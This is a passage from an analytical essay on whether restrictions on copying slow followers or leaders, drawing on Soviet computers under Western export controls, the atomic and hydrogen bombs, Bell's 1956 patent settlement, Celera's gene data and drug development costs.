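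In 1980 the CIA estimated that the Soviet bloc had been about seven years behind in general-purpose computers in the mid-1970s. It expected the bloc to be using the equivalent of early-1970s Western models in the late 1980s, a lag of at least 15 years. The forecast came from a rival's intelligence service, but Przhijalkovskiy agrees that the gap with IBM widened in the 1980s. His institute did not test a machine based on IBM's next major design until 1995, more than a decade after IBM introduced that design.

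### Did copying keep Soviet computing behind?

According to the Russian author Kuzminskiy, the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra called the Soviet decision to copy IBM's System/360 a great victory for the United States. On this view, the Soviet Union gave up its own line of research and condemned itself to following IBM.

The timing offers some support. The first Ryads reached customers in 1972, when IBM was already selling the System/370. In 1973 the CIA predicted that Ryad would keep Soviet computing behind, because Soviet factories tended to freeze a design once they started producing it.

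Copying the software also saved little time. The CIA reported in 1980 that Western experts judged the bloc had taken about as long to duplicate IBM's operating systems as IBM had taken to write them. The American copiers Mansfield studied typically needed about 70% of the innovator's time. Differences between Ryad's hardware and IBM's caused countless small problems, and managers struggled to motivate young programmers to do such tedious work. The programmers made no significant improvements to the IBM software they adapted.

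But the Soviet Union was already behind when it started copying. Dorodnitsyn told officials in 1969 that Soviet software had reached roughly the American level of 1960. All the computers in regular Soviet production in 1973 still used individual transistors, while most new American ones used integrated circuits. Copying cannot explain the original lag, though it may have prolonged it.

Other companies followed IBM's designs without falling so far behind. The American firm Amdahl and the Japanese firms Fujitsu and Hitachi built computers compatible with the System/370. By 1984 they were using an advanced type of integrated circuit that did not appear in a Ryad until 1988, in an experimental model. Unlike the Soviet Union, they had access to Western components and equipment and could license IBM's operating system.

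A Polish computer is a closer comparison, because it came from inside the Soviet bloc. Engineers in Wrocław completed the ES-1032 in 1974 with chips from the American company Texas Instruments. Przhijalkovskiy compares it with the Soviet ES-1033, which had the same basic architecture and was completed two years later. The Soviet machine was slightly faster, at 200,000 operations a second against 180,000. But it needed three cabinets for its processor, memory and channels and used 40 kilovolt-amperes of power, while the Polish machine needed one cabinet and used 23 kilovolt-amperes.

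Przhijalkovskiy concludes that components mattered far more than architecture. He had supported copying IBM in 1969, so he had a reason to blame the components. The Polish engineers also used larger circuit boards and a newer type of memory, so the chips were not the only difference. Even so, the comparison shows that with better parts, engineers who copied the same architecture could build a much smaller computer that needed far less power.

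Original design didn't guarantee success either. The large ES-1050 departed further from IBM's engineering than most Ryads, and the CIA thought its designers had made serious mistakes. For long periods after installation, some of these machines barely worked.

The evidence therefore suggests that poor components caused more of the lag than copying did. The remaining question is whether the embargo or Soviet industry was to blame for the poor components.

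The embargo clearly made it harder for the Soviet Union to obtain computer technology. By 1973 the Soviet Union had failed to buy a complete factory for integrated circuits, and the US government had refused an application to export two factories for magnetic tape and disks, worth nearly $50 million. IBM showed interest in working with the Soviet computer ministry in 1975 and 1976 but could not get US government approval. Restrictions on chips and chipmaking equipment, like those the United States now applies to AI chips, matter most to a follower with a weak chip industry of its own.

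But the embargo had many gaps. IBM sold some System/360 computers legally in Eastern Europe, where Soviet engineers could study them. Chip-making machinery reached Soviet factories from the United States, Britain, France and Japan, both legally and illegally. A French company helped build a large circuit-board factory in Minsk.

Soviet industry had many problems that the embargo did not create. The chemical industry could not reliably supply the plastic that sealed the chips, and disk makers lacked precision bearings. The defense ministry bought no more than 20% of the Ryad computers but insisted that all of them withstand blasts, which made them heavier and more expensive. It also forbade foreign components that had no Soviet equivalent, so Soviet designers could not have used the Polish team's chips even if they had been able to buy them. In its 1973 report, the CIA considered poor coordination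 the worst problem.

The embargo probably lengthened the Soviet lag, since it blocked some purchases that would have eased the worst shortages. How much of the six-to-eight-year lag it caused is unknown, because no Soviet-style economy developed computers with free access to Western technology. The Japanese firms had that access, but they also had better suppliers and had to compete for customers.

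### What the controls cost American companies

The embargo could have affected American innovation by reducing companies' sales. In *Estimate of Direct Economic Costs Associated with U.S. National Security Controls*, the economist William Finan put this cost at $9.3 billion for 1985, along with 188,000 lost jobs. A panel of the US National Academies published his estimate in 1987.

| Type of cost | Billions of dollars |
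|---|---|
| Lost exports to Western countries | 5.9 |
| Lost exports to the Soviet bloc | 1.4 |
| Paperwork and compliance | 0.5 |
| Reduced research and development | 0.5 |
| Sales blocked by license denials | 0.5 |
| Lost profits | 0.5 |

Almost two thirds of the cost came from lost sales to Western countries, which the embargo did not target. US rules were stricter than those of other CoCom members, and foreign buyers needed American permission to resell many products. In Europe, the panel heard repeatedly that companies were switching to non-US suppliers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *High-Tech Sale Curbs Found to Sap Jobs, Funds*. British machine makers had likewise complained of losing foreign sales to Belgium.

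The $5.9 billion estimate rests on evidence from one industry. Finan used a change in the rules for analytic instruments to estimate that controls reduced those exports to other CoCom countries by 7% to 12%. He then assumed a 10% loss for all exports to these countries under individual licenses. He adjusted this percentage for other countries and types of license, based largely on interviews and a survey. For the Soviet bloc, he assumed that US firms would have won about 10% of a $14.4 billion market without the extra American restrictions.

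The total also counts some money twice, because sales revenue already includes what companies would have spent on research or kept as profit. But Finan left out long-term damage and several other costs, and considered his estimate conservative. Richard Perle, the Pentagon official who oversaw the controls, denounced the report, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Battle once again joined over US limits on high-tech exports*.

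Elwell, an economist at the Congressional Research Service, later argued that an economy as a whole loses much less than the value of its lost exports, because workers and factories can make something else. Drawing on studies of other trade policies, he estimated the loss at 5% to 35% of lost exports. For Finan's $7.3 billion of lost exports, that would be about $0.4 billion to $2.6 billion.

Finan's estimate that controls reduced research spending in the affected industries by 1% to 2% is the most relevant figure for the pace of American innovation. He calculated this reduction, rather than observing it, by assuming that companies would have spent their usual share of the lost revenue on research. Elwell considered any effect on long-run growth very uncertain, but noted that companies at the technological frontier may need large foreign markets to pay for their research.

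There is no evidence that American computer companies relaxed because of the embargo. The Soviet bloc sold few computers in the West, so the embargo did little to reduce competition for IBM, which still faced Amdahl, Fujitsu and Hitachi. How fast IBM would have innovated without the embargo is unknown.

Finan also found that the controls cost American companies the most on less advanced products. Buyers could easily find foreign substitutes for these, so the controls lost the companies many sales but deprived the Soviet Union of little. The most militarily important products had few foreign substitutes, but about 94% of the trade that required licenses was in less sensitive goods. An embargo limited to the most important products would have preserved most of the security benefit at a much lower cost to American companies.

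## The atomic bomb: secrecy, scarce materials and a follower that sped up the leader

Britain and the CoCom countries tried to keep machines from followers, while the United States tried to withhold both the knowledge and the raw material needed for the atomic bomb. The United States was the only country with the bomb for just over four years, until the Soviet Union tested a copy in August 1949. The US government then pressed ahead with a far more powerful weapon, so the case also offers some evidence of how a leader responds when a follower catches up.

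### What the first bombs cost

The Manhattan Project, the American wartime program that built the first atomic bombs, cost $1.89 billion through the end of 1945, according to Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project*. Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs, accounted for only $74 million, or 4%. The historian Alex Wellerstein estimates in *The price of the Manhattan Project* (2013) that about 80% of the money went to plants for making fissile material, the enriched uranium or plutonium that every atomic bomb needs.

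A follower that stole every drawing at Los Alamos would therefore have avoided only a small part of the cost. Stolen information could in principle have saved money on the production plants too, because the Americans had paid for several methods at once without knowing which would work best. But the Soviet Union was in a hurry and also tried every method.

### How the secret got out

Secrecy failed years before there was a bomb to copy. In July 1941 a British government committee reported that a bomb was feasible, and by October a Soviet agent had sent the report to Moscow. David Holloway, a historian of the Soviet program, says in an Atomic Heritage Foundation interview (*David Holloway's Interview*, 2018) that the Soviet government did nothing with the report at first. German troops were approaching Moscow, and the secret police chief, Lavrenty Beria, suspected a trap.

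Secrecy also helped reveal the American project. The Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American journals had stopped publishing papers on nuclear physics, concluded that the Americans had a secret project, and wrote to Stalin in April 1942 to urge a Soviet one. The physicist Rudolf Peierls, who described the episode in The New York Review of Books in 1995, thought it unclear whether the letter alone would have made a difference.

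The most useful spy was Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who worked at Los Alamos as part of the British team. He gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the American bomb in June 1945. The Soviet project still stayed small until August 20, two weeks after the bombing of Hiroshima, when Stalin made it the country's highest priority. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on August 29, 1949. One of the chief designers told Holloway that they had copied the American design because they were under pressure to finish quickly.

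Without espionage, the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952, according to the best estimates in *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995), a Carnegie Quarterly article about Holloway's history. By that estimate, spying saved two or three years, while the Federation of American Scientists mentions estimates of about two. Both figures are counterfactual judgments, but they imply that even perfect secrecy would have extended the American monopoly by only a few years.

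### Why the copy still took four years

The Soviet Union had the design and knew from Hiroshima that a bomb would work, but it still took about as long as the Manhattan Project to build one. According to the historian Michael Gordin in *How Long Until Armageddon?*, a shortage of uranium, run-down heavy industry and the competing needs of the civilian economy slowed it most.

The uranium shortage was partly deliberate. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, secured 97% of the world's known uranium for the United States and its partners. American troops removed about 1,000 tons of uranium oxide from a part of Germany that the Soviet Union was due to occupy, and Groves had a German uranium plant bombed. From April 1946, Western governments also restricted exports of equipment that could help produce uranium.

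In August 1945 Soviet leaders did not know where they would get enough uranium. A Soviet team had found 100 tons of uranium oxide hidden in a German town, and the head of the Soviet project estimated that this find saved a year in building the first experimental reactor. The shortage eased after 1946, when the Soviet Union found large deposits in its zone of Germany. By 1951 the project employed more than 600,000 people, about half of them mining or prospecting for uranium.

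Like most people, Groves had assumed that uranium was rare. It was fairly common, but nobody had looked hard for it before the war because it had few uses. Controlling a scarce input, whether uranium or the advanced chips that the United States now restricts for Chinese AI developers, delays a follower only until it finds or makes its own supply.

### How the restrictions misled the Americans

In July 1948 the CIA put the earliest possible date for a Soviet bomb at mid-1950 and the most probable date at mid-1953. It repeated this estimate on August 24, 1949, five days before the first Soviet test. Burr adds in *Intelligence and the Detection of the First Soviet Nuclear Test, September 1949* that CIA analysts gave the 1953 date again three days before President Truman announced the test.

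The analysts erred partly because they trusted the restrictions. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) reports that in 1947, shipments from a chemical works in East Germany implied that Soviet factories could be producing up to 60 tons of uranium metal a month. The analysts discounted this evidence because the figure was far more than they believed Soviet uranium reserves could support.

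Gordin points out that people with more access to secret information tended to expect a longer monopoly. Groves, who knew how much uranium he controlled, told Congress in 1945 that another country might need up to 20 years to build a bomb. The physicists Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz, writing in 1946, said five. Groves based his estimate partly on his low opinion of Soviet engineers, not only on the uranium monopoly. But a leader that overrates its restrictions will also overrate its lead, and may be unprepared when the lead ends.

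### Shutting out an ally

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 cut Britain off from American nuclear information, even though Britain had helped the American bomb project. British scientists had worked at Los Alamos, and the 1941 British report that reached Moscow had also gone to Washington, where it helped persuade President Roosevelt to explore a bomb.

Britain tested its own bomb in October 1952, more than three years after the Soviet Union. Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, notes that both countries learned from Fuchs. Britain had Fuchs himself, while the Soviet Union had only his documents. Britain's later test suggests that Stalin's willingness to spend mattered more than having Fuchs in person. It is unclear how much sooner Britain would have had a bomb if the Americans had kept sharing information. The Americans later resumed cooperation and helped Britain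 equip its submarines with nuclear missiles.

### What outsiders could work out for themselves

By the 1960s American officials worried that many more countries would get the bomb. In the spring of 1964 the Livermore weapons laboratory in California began the Nth Country Experiment, a test of whether newcomers could design a bomb without secret information. It hired two physicists who had recently finished their PhDs, David Dobson and David Pipkorn. Robert Selden joined them in 1965, and Pipkorn left in 1966.

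They could use only published sources and unclassified computing and other technical support. According to the National Security Archive (2025), which has published documents from the project, they could communicate with their supervisors only in writing, so that nobody would give them a hint by raising an eyebrow. They finished a design in December 1966 after about three person-years of work. The State Department called it workable in a notice, and Dobson recalled that James Frank, a senior Livermore scientist, told them the explosion would have been of the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima.

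Wellerstein (2012), in *Re-examining the Nth Country Experiment*, doubted that the project had shown so much. Censors had removed most of the laboratory's evaluation, but in one surviving passage the evaluators wrote that the physicists' confidence in their predicted yield seemed unwarranted. In the documents published in 2025, Frank told officials that the experiment had succeeded, which weakens this objection somewhat. But nobody built or tested the design, so the claim of success rests on the laboratory's calculations and judgment.

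The experiment also doesn't show that just anyone could have done it. Frank told officials that the three men were in the top quarter of American physics PhDs. Unlike the scientists at Los Alamos, they knew from the start that a bomb was possible, and they could read 20 years of published research.

They also did not have to produce any fissile material, which the project's report identified as the main expense. The report estimated that the necessary plants would cost about $60 million to build and about $10 million a year to run. That was far less than the Manhattan Project had spent, but it was still an industrial undertaking for a government, with several hundred employees. The experiment is therefore reasonable evidence that secrecy about design could no longer stop a capable country, but it is little evidence of how quickly such a country could have a bomb.

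MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argue that documents can never convey everything a bomb maker needs. Some of what is missing is tacit knowledge, which is skill that people acquire by practice and cannot fully write down, such as how to ride a bicycle. If bomb making depends on it, a follower with a complete set of plans must still learn much of the work by trial and error. In a newspaper article that year, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, they pointed out that the Soviet Union and Britain both set out to copy the American bomb and both took longer than the original project.

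That comparison is weakened by the fact that the Soviet Union also had to find uranium and build plants in a country devastated by war. Dennis gives an American example in which materials were not the problem. When Livermore opened in 1952, its staff had access to everything Los Alamos had written down, but their first two tests still failed. However, they were trying new kinds of design, which would have been risky even for experienced designers. Dennis concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge makes a program slower and more expensive but probably will not stop it.

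### How the Soviet test sped up the hydrogen bomb

American scientists had been thinking since the war about a hydrogen bomb, which could be hundreds of times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. In April 1946 a conference at Los Alamos reviewed the latest ideas and considered what further research a test would require. Fuchs attended, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025). The work continued for three years without becoming a national priority, and the ideas from the conference proved misleading.

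Truman announced the Soviet atomic test on September 23, 1949. The government's scientific advisers on atomic energy opposed going ahead with the hydrogen bomb, partly because they considered it a weapon of genocide. On January 31, 1950, Truman publicly committed the country to it anyway, directing the Atomic Energy Commission to continue the work. The United States tested its first hydrogen device in November 1952.

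The timing strongly suggests that the Soviet test brought this decision forward. The idea had been available for years, but the order came four months after the Americans learned they had lost their monopoly. It is less clear how much sooner the weapon itself arrived. The United States had no workable design in January 1950, so an earlier order might not have produced an earlier bomb. Other events would also have increased the pressure on Truman. Fuchs signed a confession four days before the order, and the Korean War began that June.

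Truman's announcement then sped up Soviet work on the hydrogen bomb. Soviet scientists had concluded in the summer of 1949 that such a bomb was probably possible and had recommended going ahead, but Beria was preoccupied with the first atomic test and did nothing. After the announcement he immediately asked for draft orders, and Stalin signed them before the end of February 1950. In his covering letter, Beria argued that the Soviet Union needed the weapon because its enemy was going to have it.

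| Milestone | United States | Soviet Union | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experimental reactor | December 1942 | December 1946 | 4 years |
| Atomic bomb test | July 1945 | August 1949 | 4 years |
| First thermonuclear test | November 1952 | August 1953 | 9 months |
| First test above one megaton | November 1952 | November 1955 | 3 years |

The nine-month lag shocked the United States, according to the Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project*, but it understates how far behind the Soviet Union was. The American device of 1952 yielded about 10 megatons, compared with 0.4 megatons for the Soviet device of 1953. The Soviet Union did not exceed one megaton until 1955.

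Still, the three-year lag was shorter than the one for the atomic bomb, even though Soviet designers had much less help from spies. Fuchs had passed on the misleading ideas from 1946, and Holloway found no evidence of later leaks. Soviet physicists devised a different principle for the 1953 device and then appear to have reached the more powerful design on their own. By then they had their own uranium, plants and experienced staff, so American secrecy had less effect.

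The Soviet atomic test also helped prompt NSC 68, a government report of April 1950 that called for much higher American military spending. The United States had 13 nuclear weapons in 1947, 56 in 1948, about 1,000 by 1953 and more than 20,000 by 1960. The small early numbers fit the theory that a leader without a close rival moves slowly. But the stockpile was already growing quickly before the Soviet test, and the Korean War gave the government another reason to expand it.

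### Why so few countries followed

In March 1963 President Kennedy warned that there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by the 1970s. By the end of that decade only six countries had openly tested a nuclear explosive: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, China and India. Israel was widely believed to have bombs as well. Even now there are only nine.

Secrecy cannot explain this, since design information became easier to find over time. But every new nuclear power needs its own fissile material, and the plants that make it are large, expensive and hard to hide. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and agree to inspections of their nuclear material. In return, they can get help with civilian nuclear power. After India's 1974 test used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes, the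 main exporting countries agreed on common limits on what they would sell.

These controls have worked best against countries that needed to buy equipment abroad and could not mobilize on Stalin's scale. Iraq spent heavily on a secret program but had not made enough material for a single bomb by its defeat in the 1991 Gulf War. Other countries built bombs despite the controls. Pakistan obtained enrichment technology from Europe through the engineer A.Q. Khan. North Korea joined the treaty, left it in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

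Many countries that could have built a bomb chose not to. In 1946 Bethe and Seitz considered what it would take for the Soviet Union, France, China, Argentina, Sweden or Switzerland to make one. Only the first three built one. Alliances gave some countries less reason to want a bomb. The United States promised to defend West Germany, Japan and South Korea. It could also threaten to withdraw its protection, as it did in the 1970s to press South Korea to abandon a secret weapons program.

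Sweden and Switzerland were neutral, so alliances do not explain why they did not build bombs. Norms may have mattered more. As more countries joined the treaty, building a bomb increasingly meant breaking a public promise or joining a small group of outsiders. South Africa built six bombs, dismantled them and joined the treaty in 1991. Historians cannot fully separate these influences, and some countries would not have built bombs whatever the rules. The gap between the number of nuclear powers Kennedy warned of and the actual number therefore overstates what the restrictions achieved.

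In 1945 the Soviet Union had made no such promise and had no ally with a bomb to protect it. Holloway argues that Stalin saw the American monopoly as a greater danger than the bomb itself, so keeping the bomb from him made him want it more.

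## Bell's patents and Celera's genes: letting followers in and keeping them out

Two American episodes come closer to an experiment than the cases of textile machines, Soviet computers and the atomic bomb, where nobody could observe what would have happened without the restriction. In 1956 the US government made the telephone company AT&T open its patents to other firms, and from 2001 to 2003 the company Celera restricted the use of some human gene sequences while others were free to use. In both cases economists could compare follow-on innovation from the affected inventions or genes with that from similar ones that were unaffected.

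### What Bell had to give away

In the 1950s the Bell System, made up of AT&T and its subsidiaries, controlled 98% of long-distance telephone facilities in the United States and 85% of local ones. Its manufacturing arm, Western Electric, made more than 90% of the country's telephone equipment. Its research arm, Bell Labs, had invented the transistor and the solar cell.

The government sued in 1949 to separate Western Electric from AT&T. It alleged that Bell shut rivals out of the equipment market, partly by refusing to license its patents. The Defense Department, which relied on Bell Labs, lobbied against a breakup, and the settlement of January 1956 kept the company intact. Bell had to license its existing patents for free and later ones for a reasonable fee. It also had to stay out of every industry except telecommunications.

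The settlement covered 7,820 patents, or 1.3% of all US patents then in force. Bell had previously charged licensees 1% to 6% of their sales price. About 58% of the patents were mainly useful outside telecommunications, because Bell Labs had done much basic science and wartime research.

### More inventions, mostly from newcomers

Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2017), in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, used patent citations to measure the effect. A new patent must cite the earlier patents it builds on, so citations give a rough count of follow-on inventions. They matched 4,533 Bell patents published before the lawsuit with about 70,000 patents from other owners. The matched patents came from the same year and field, and other inventors had cited them equally often before 1949.

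Other companies cited the two groups at the same rate until 1954. From 1955, after Bell had offered to license its patents, they cited the Bell patents more. The difference lasted until about 1960, when the average Bell patent in the sample expired. Each Bell patent received about 0.135 citations a year from other companies, 17% more than the estimated 0.115 it would have received without the settlement. If the effect was the same for all 7,820 patents, they received roughly 940 extra citations in total.

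General Electric, RCA, Westinghouse and ITT could already use Bell's patents under earlier agreements, and they did not cite them more after the settlement. If other companies had cited the patents more only because interest in Bell's fields was growing, these four should have done so too.

After the settlement, young firms and individual inventors with few patents cited Bell's patents 32% more, and everyone else cited them 6% more. The newcomers accounted for about 70% of the increase. Bell had previously preferred to swap licenses with other patent owners, and newcomers had few patents to offer in exchange.

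Other companies also applied for about 25% more patents than they otherwise would have in narrow fields containing at least one of the freed patents, and the difference kept growing after Bell's patents expired. This evidence is weaker because the increase began in 1953, before the settlement. Bell had started licensing the transistor by then, but the increase remains when computer patents are left out.

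### Free patents but no customers

Almost none of the extra inventions were in telephone equipment, the industry the lawsuit was about. The version of the study Watzinger and colleagues published in 2020 also found a lasting increase only outside telecommunications.

A rival could now make any device covered by Bell's old patents, but it had hardly anyone to sell to. Bell's local telephone companies bought their equipment from Western Electric and refused to connect telephones that Western Electric had not made. One witness told Congress that, without a market, it was "a useless thing to be permitted to manufacture under patent."

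The government sued again in 1974, and Bell was broken up in 1984. Watzinger and Schnitzer (2022), in *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation*, found that American inventors produced 19% more telecommunications patents after the breakup. Companies unrelated to Bell drove the increase. Bell's successors patented less but produced as many top inventions as before. There was evidently more to invent in telecommunications, so the lack of customers explains the earlier result better than a lack of ideas does.

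### The transistor licenses

Bell had opened its most important invention, the transistor, to other companies four years before the settlement. In April 1952 more than 100 people from about 40 companies attended a nine-day course on how transistors worked and how to make them. Over 30 companies then bought licenses, each paying a $25,000 advance on royalties. Bell set the royalty at 5% of the transistor's selling price and cut it to 2% in 1953.

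Bell's managers did not want to provoke the government by charging high prices during the lawsuit. Some Bell engineers also hoped to learn from other companies' improvements, the benefit of being copied that Bessen and Maskin describe in theory. The licensees included a struggling young Japanese company, later called Sony, which built a successful pocket radio. Jack Kilby, who later co-invented the integrated circuit, took Bell's course for his employer.

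Nagler, Schnitzer and Watzinger (2021) estimate in *Fostering the Diffusion of General Purpose Technologies* that licensing and training increased other companies' citations to the transistor patents by about 135%. This was far larger than the increase after the 1956 settlement, which came mainly from the cited patent's own field. More than 40% of the increase from licensing and training came from other fields.

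When the royalty fell to zero in 1956, citations did not rise further. Followers apparently gained much more from being allowed to use the transistor than from no longer having to pay for it. A modest fee may therefore do little to hold back follow-on innovation, even where refusing to license would hold it back a lot.

Training probably also helped. Companies that sent staff to Bell's courses increased their citations to about seven times the level for comparable patents, while companies that did not attend roughly doubled theirs. But the companies that attended were probably the most interested to begin with. Those that did not attend still produced about two thirds of the total increase, perhaps helped by "Ma Bell's cookbook," the books Bell published from the course.

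The 135% figure is uncertain because no other patents of the time were closely comparable to the transistor patents, so Nagler and colleagues also compared how often different industries cited the transistor patents. Citations from outside telecommunications jumped after 1952, while those from telecommunications, where Bell still controlled the market, barely changed. This is evidence that licensing mattered, but it does not show whether licensing led to additional inventions or only made them happen sooner.

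### What happened to Bell's own research

Bell built on its own freed patents slightly less often, but this offset only about 30% of the increase among other companies, so total follow-on innovation still rose.

Overall, Bell's research continued to grow. AT&T spent a steady 0.5% of its revenue on research from 1949 to 1960, while that revenue more than doubled. Bell Labs grew from 6,000 employees in 1950 to 10,000 in 1955 and 12,000 in 1960. In 1959 two of its researchers invented the type of transistor that is now the most manufactured device in history. The company filed slightly fewer patents than if it had kept pace with other firms in its fields, and it shifted its research toward telecommunications, the only business still open to it.

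But Bell was an unusual leader. Regulators set its prices to give it a fair return on its investment, so it had little reason to cut research. It could still charge for new patents, and it was barred from the industries where most of its new imitators worked. An unregulated company that had to compete with its licensees might have responded differently.

The settlement was also mild compared with the breakup Bell had feared. AT&T's shares outperformed the market by about 11% in early 1954, as a deal became likely. Even so, Bell appears to have delayed new patents at the patent office from early 1955 so that they would be issued after the cutoff for free licensing.

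### How Celera restricted its genes

The Human Genome Project, a publicly funded effort to read all human DNA, began in 1990. It required its laboratories to put each new sequence online within 24 hours. Celera set out in 1998 to do the same job privately in three years. Both published draft genomes in February 2001. Celera then stopped sequencing, while the public project continued and by 2003 had covered every gene in Celera's draft.

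In the meantime, about 1,700 genes, or 6% of the total, were available only from Celera. Anyone could view the data for free after agreeing not to redistribute or commercialize it, and academics could use it for noncommercial research. Companies had to negotiate a license before selling anything based on it. Drug companies reportedly paid $5 million to $15 million a year for access although they knew the data would soon be free, so even two years of lead time was evidently valuable to them.

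Williams (2010), in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, compared Celera's genes with other genes first sequenced in 2001.

| Outcome by 2009 | Celera genes | Other genes sequenced in 2001 |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of scientific papers since 2001 | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| At least tentative evidence linking the gene to a trait or disease | 40% | 56% |
| Strong evidence of such a link | 4.6% | 7.3% |
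| Used in a diagnostic test | 3.0% | 5.4% |

These differences exaggerate the effect of Celera's restrictions. The public project had deliberately sequenced some medically important genes early, so the genes left to Celera were less promising on average. Williams adjusted for this by counting how many papers scientists had published about each gene before 2001. Across several such tests, she estimates a shortfall of roughly 20% to 30% in later research and products.

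Several things could have discouraged researchers. Companies usually negotiated with Celera after making a discovery, when they had already spent their money and were in a weak bargaining position. They also had to reveal their idea to Celera, which developed its own products and could have copied the idea. Academics were formally free to publish, but one scientist told Williams she was unsure whether she could share the data with her own graduate students.

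### How long the shortfall lasted

Research on a gene increased in the year the public project released it and stayed at the higher level until the data ended in 2009. The release did not bring a burst of papers, so scientists do not seem to have been withholding finished work until the restrictions ended.

The most convincing comparison uses only Celera's genes. The public project released 1,047 of them in 2002 and 635 in 2003, and earlier publications did not predict which genes it released first. The two groups soon attracted similar numbers of new papers each year, but by the end of 2009 scientists had linked fewer of the genes released in 2003 to a trait or disease.

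That group's results were statistically indistinguishable from the earlier group's a year before, so an extra year of restriction seems to have delayed knowledge by about a year. Research then moved at a similar pace for both groups, but the later one did not catch up. In the terms used for AI models, the restriction caused a lasting lag but no permanent loss of speed.

Williams could not tell how much research moved from restricted genes to unrestricted ones. If scientists who avoided a Celera gene made equally useful discoveries elsewhere, total innovation fell by less than 20% to 30%, and possibly not at all.

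### Why gene patents had no such effect

Williams and Bhaven Sampat later found a different result for gene patents. On average, the patents had no important effect on later research or commercial investment (Sampat and Williams 2019, *How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation?*).

A simple comparison would have been misleading here too, but in the opposite direction. According to an American Economic Association summary, patented genes attracted more follow-on innovation than unpatented ones because researchers tried to patent the genes that looked most valuable. Sampat and Williams therefore used data on both successful and unsuccessful applications. They also made use of the fact that some patent examiners approve applications more readily than others, an approach that Ouellette (2015) highly recommended in *Sampat & Williams on the Effect of Gene Patents on Follow-on Innovation*. If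 the choice of examiner is unrelated to a gene's promise, it works somewhat like a lottery for patents.

The results for Celera and for gene patents can both be right, because the restrictions were different. Patent applicants must disclose the invention, so other scientists can read about a patented gene without signing anything. Researchers had to accept Celera's terms before they could see a sequence, which could deter them earlier, before they had a product to license.

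The Celera study also used a different comparison. It compared Celera's genes with genes in the public domain, while the patent study relied on genes for which someone had at least applied for a patent. Researchers often could not know whether an application would succeed. If the possibility of a patent discouraged them, research would have suffered whether or not the patent was granted, and the patent study's comparison would miss that harm. A few patents could also have done harm even if the average effect was zero.

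### Which patents hold followers back

Court decisions provide another test, because the US Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit assigns judges to patent cases at random, and some judges are more likely than others to invalidate patents. Galasso and Schankerman (2015), in *Patents and Cumulative Innovation*, used this random assignment to estimate that invalidating a patent increases citations to it by 50% on average.

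The increase came in computers, electronics and medical instruments, but not in drugs, chemicals or mechanical technologies. Yet drugs were the industry where Mansfield found that patents raised the cost of copying the most. A patent can evidently make a product harder to copy without preventing others from inventing something new.

Firm size mattered just as much, because the whole effect came from cases in which a large company lost its patent and small firms then built on the invention. This matches the Bell case, where newcomers gained most, and suggests that large companies can usually negotiate the right to use a patented invention.

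The 50% figure probably overstates the effect of a typical patent, since companies rarely go to court over unimportant ones. Watzinger and colleagues point out that other studies of patent removal in biotechnology and chemistry found increases of 10% to 20%, closer to their own 17%.

Restrictions may also narrow the range of ideas that people try. Williams cites a study of genetically engineered mice to which the chemical company DuPont held rights. When the restrictions on these mice ended, citations to papers on them rose by 20% to 40% relative to papers on other mice. The study also found evidence that the restrictions had reduced the diversity of experiments. Bessen and Maskin's argument for letting followers in depends on such diversity.

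### Whether there would have been anything to build on

All of these studies examine existing inventions, so they don't show how many inventions companies would have made if they had expected to lose control of them.

Suppose every invention attracts 17% more follow-on work when it is freely available, as Bell's patents did. If inventors foresee free access and produce 10% fewer original inventions, total follow-on work still rises by about 5%, because 0.90 × 1.17 = 1.05. If they produce 20% fewer, it falls by about 6%. Total follow-on work rises only if the drop in original inventions is less than about 15%.

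We don't know whether the loss would be that large. Firms told Mansfield that without patents they would have dropped about half of their patented innovations. They probably exaggerated, but even after a heavy discount the figure could be close to 15%. Bell's experience doesn't answer the question, because Bell had made its existing inventions without expecting the settlement and could still charge for new ones.

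Celera's case shows how the two effects can oppose each other. After Celera announced its plans, the public project moved its target for finishing from 2005 to 2003 and promised an early draft, and many observers credited the competition. If Celera started sequencing because it expected to sell restricted data, those restrictions may have made the whole genome available sooner, even though they held back research on Celera's genes. Even the genes that Celera restricted longest were freely available two years before the public project's original deadline.

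Williams suggests that a lump-sum payment might have avoided the conflict. The government could have bought Celera's data and released it immediately, which would have rewarded Celera and let other researchers proceed with their work. But to encourage companies to enter such a race, the government would have to convince them beforehand that it would pay.

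## Medicines: costly discovery, cheap copies and legal delay

The effect of expected copying on invention is easier to see in drug research than in the Bell and Celera cases, because commercial databases track drug projects from their earliest tests, years before anyone can sell a copy. Medicines are also the clearest case in which a legal delay on copies lets companies recover the cost of inventing. Drug companies rely on patents far more than most other firms do.

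### What a new drug costs, and what a copy costs

A company that has found a promising molecule tests it in the laboratory and then in people, in Phase I, II and III clinical trials. Going from discovery to approval takes 8.6 to 11.5 years on average, according to European Commission figures cited in *Patents, Data Exclusivity, and the Development of New Drugs* (Gaessler and Wagner, 2019). ITIF's *Can Competition Hurt Innovation?* (2015) puts it at 12 years.

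Estimates of the cost of developing a new drug range from $500 million to $2.6 billion, partly because analysts disagree about how to count failed projects and the years investors wait for a return. Branstetter, Chatterjee and Higgins (2014) note in *Generic Competition and the Incentives for Early-Stage Pharmaceutical Innovation* that the $2.6 billion estimate has drawn considerable criticism, but they have no doubt that costs are high and rising.

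Most of the money spent on developing medicines goes on testing. The European Commission estimated that research-based drug companies spend 1.5% of their revenue on basic research, including the search for new molecules, and 15.5% on trials, tests and approval.

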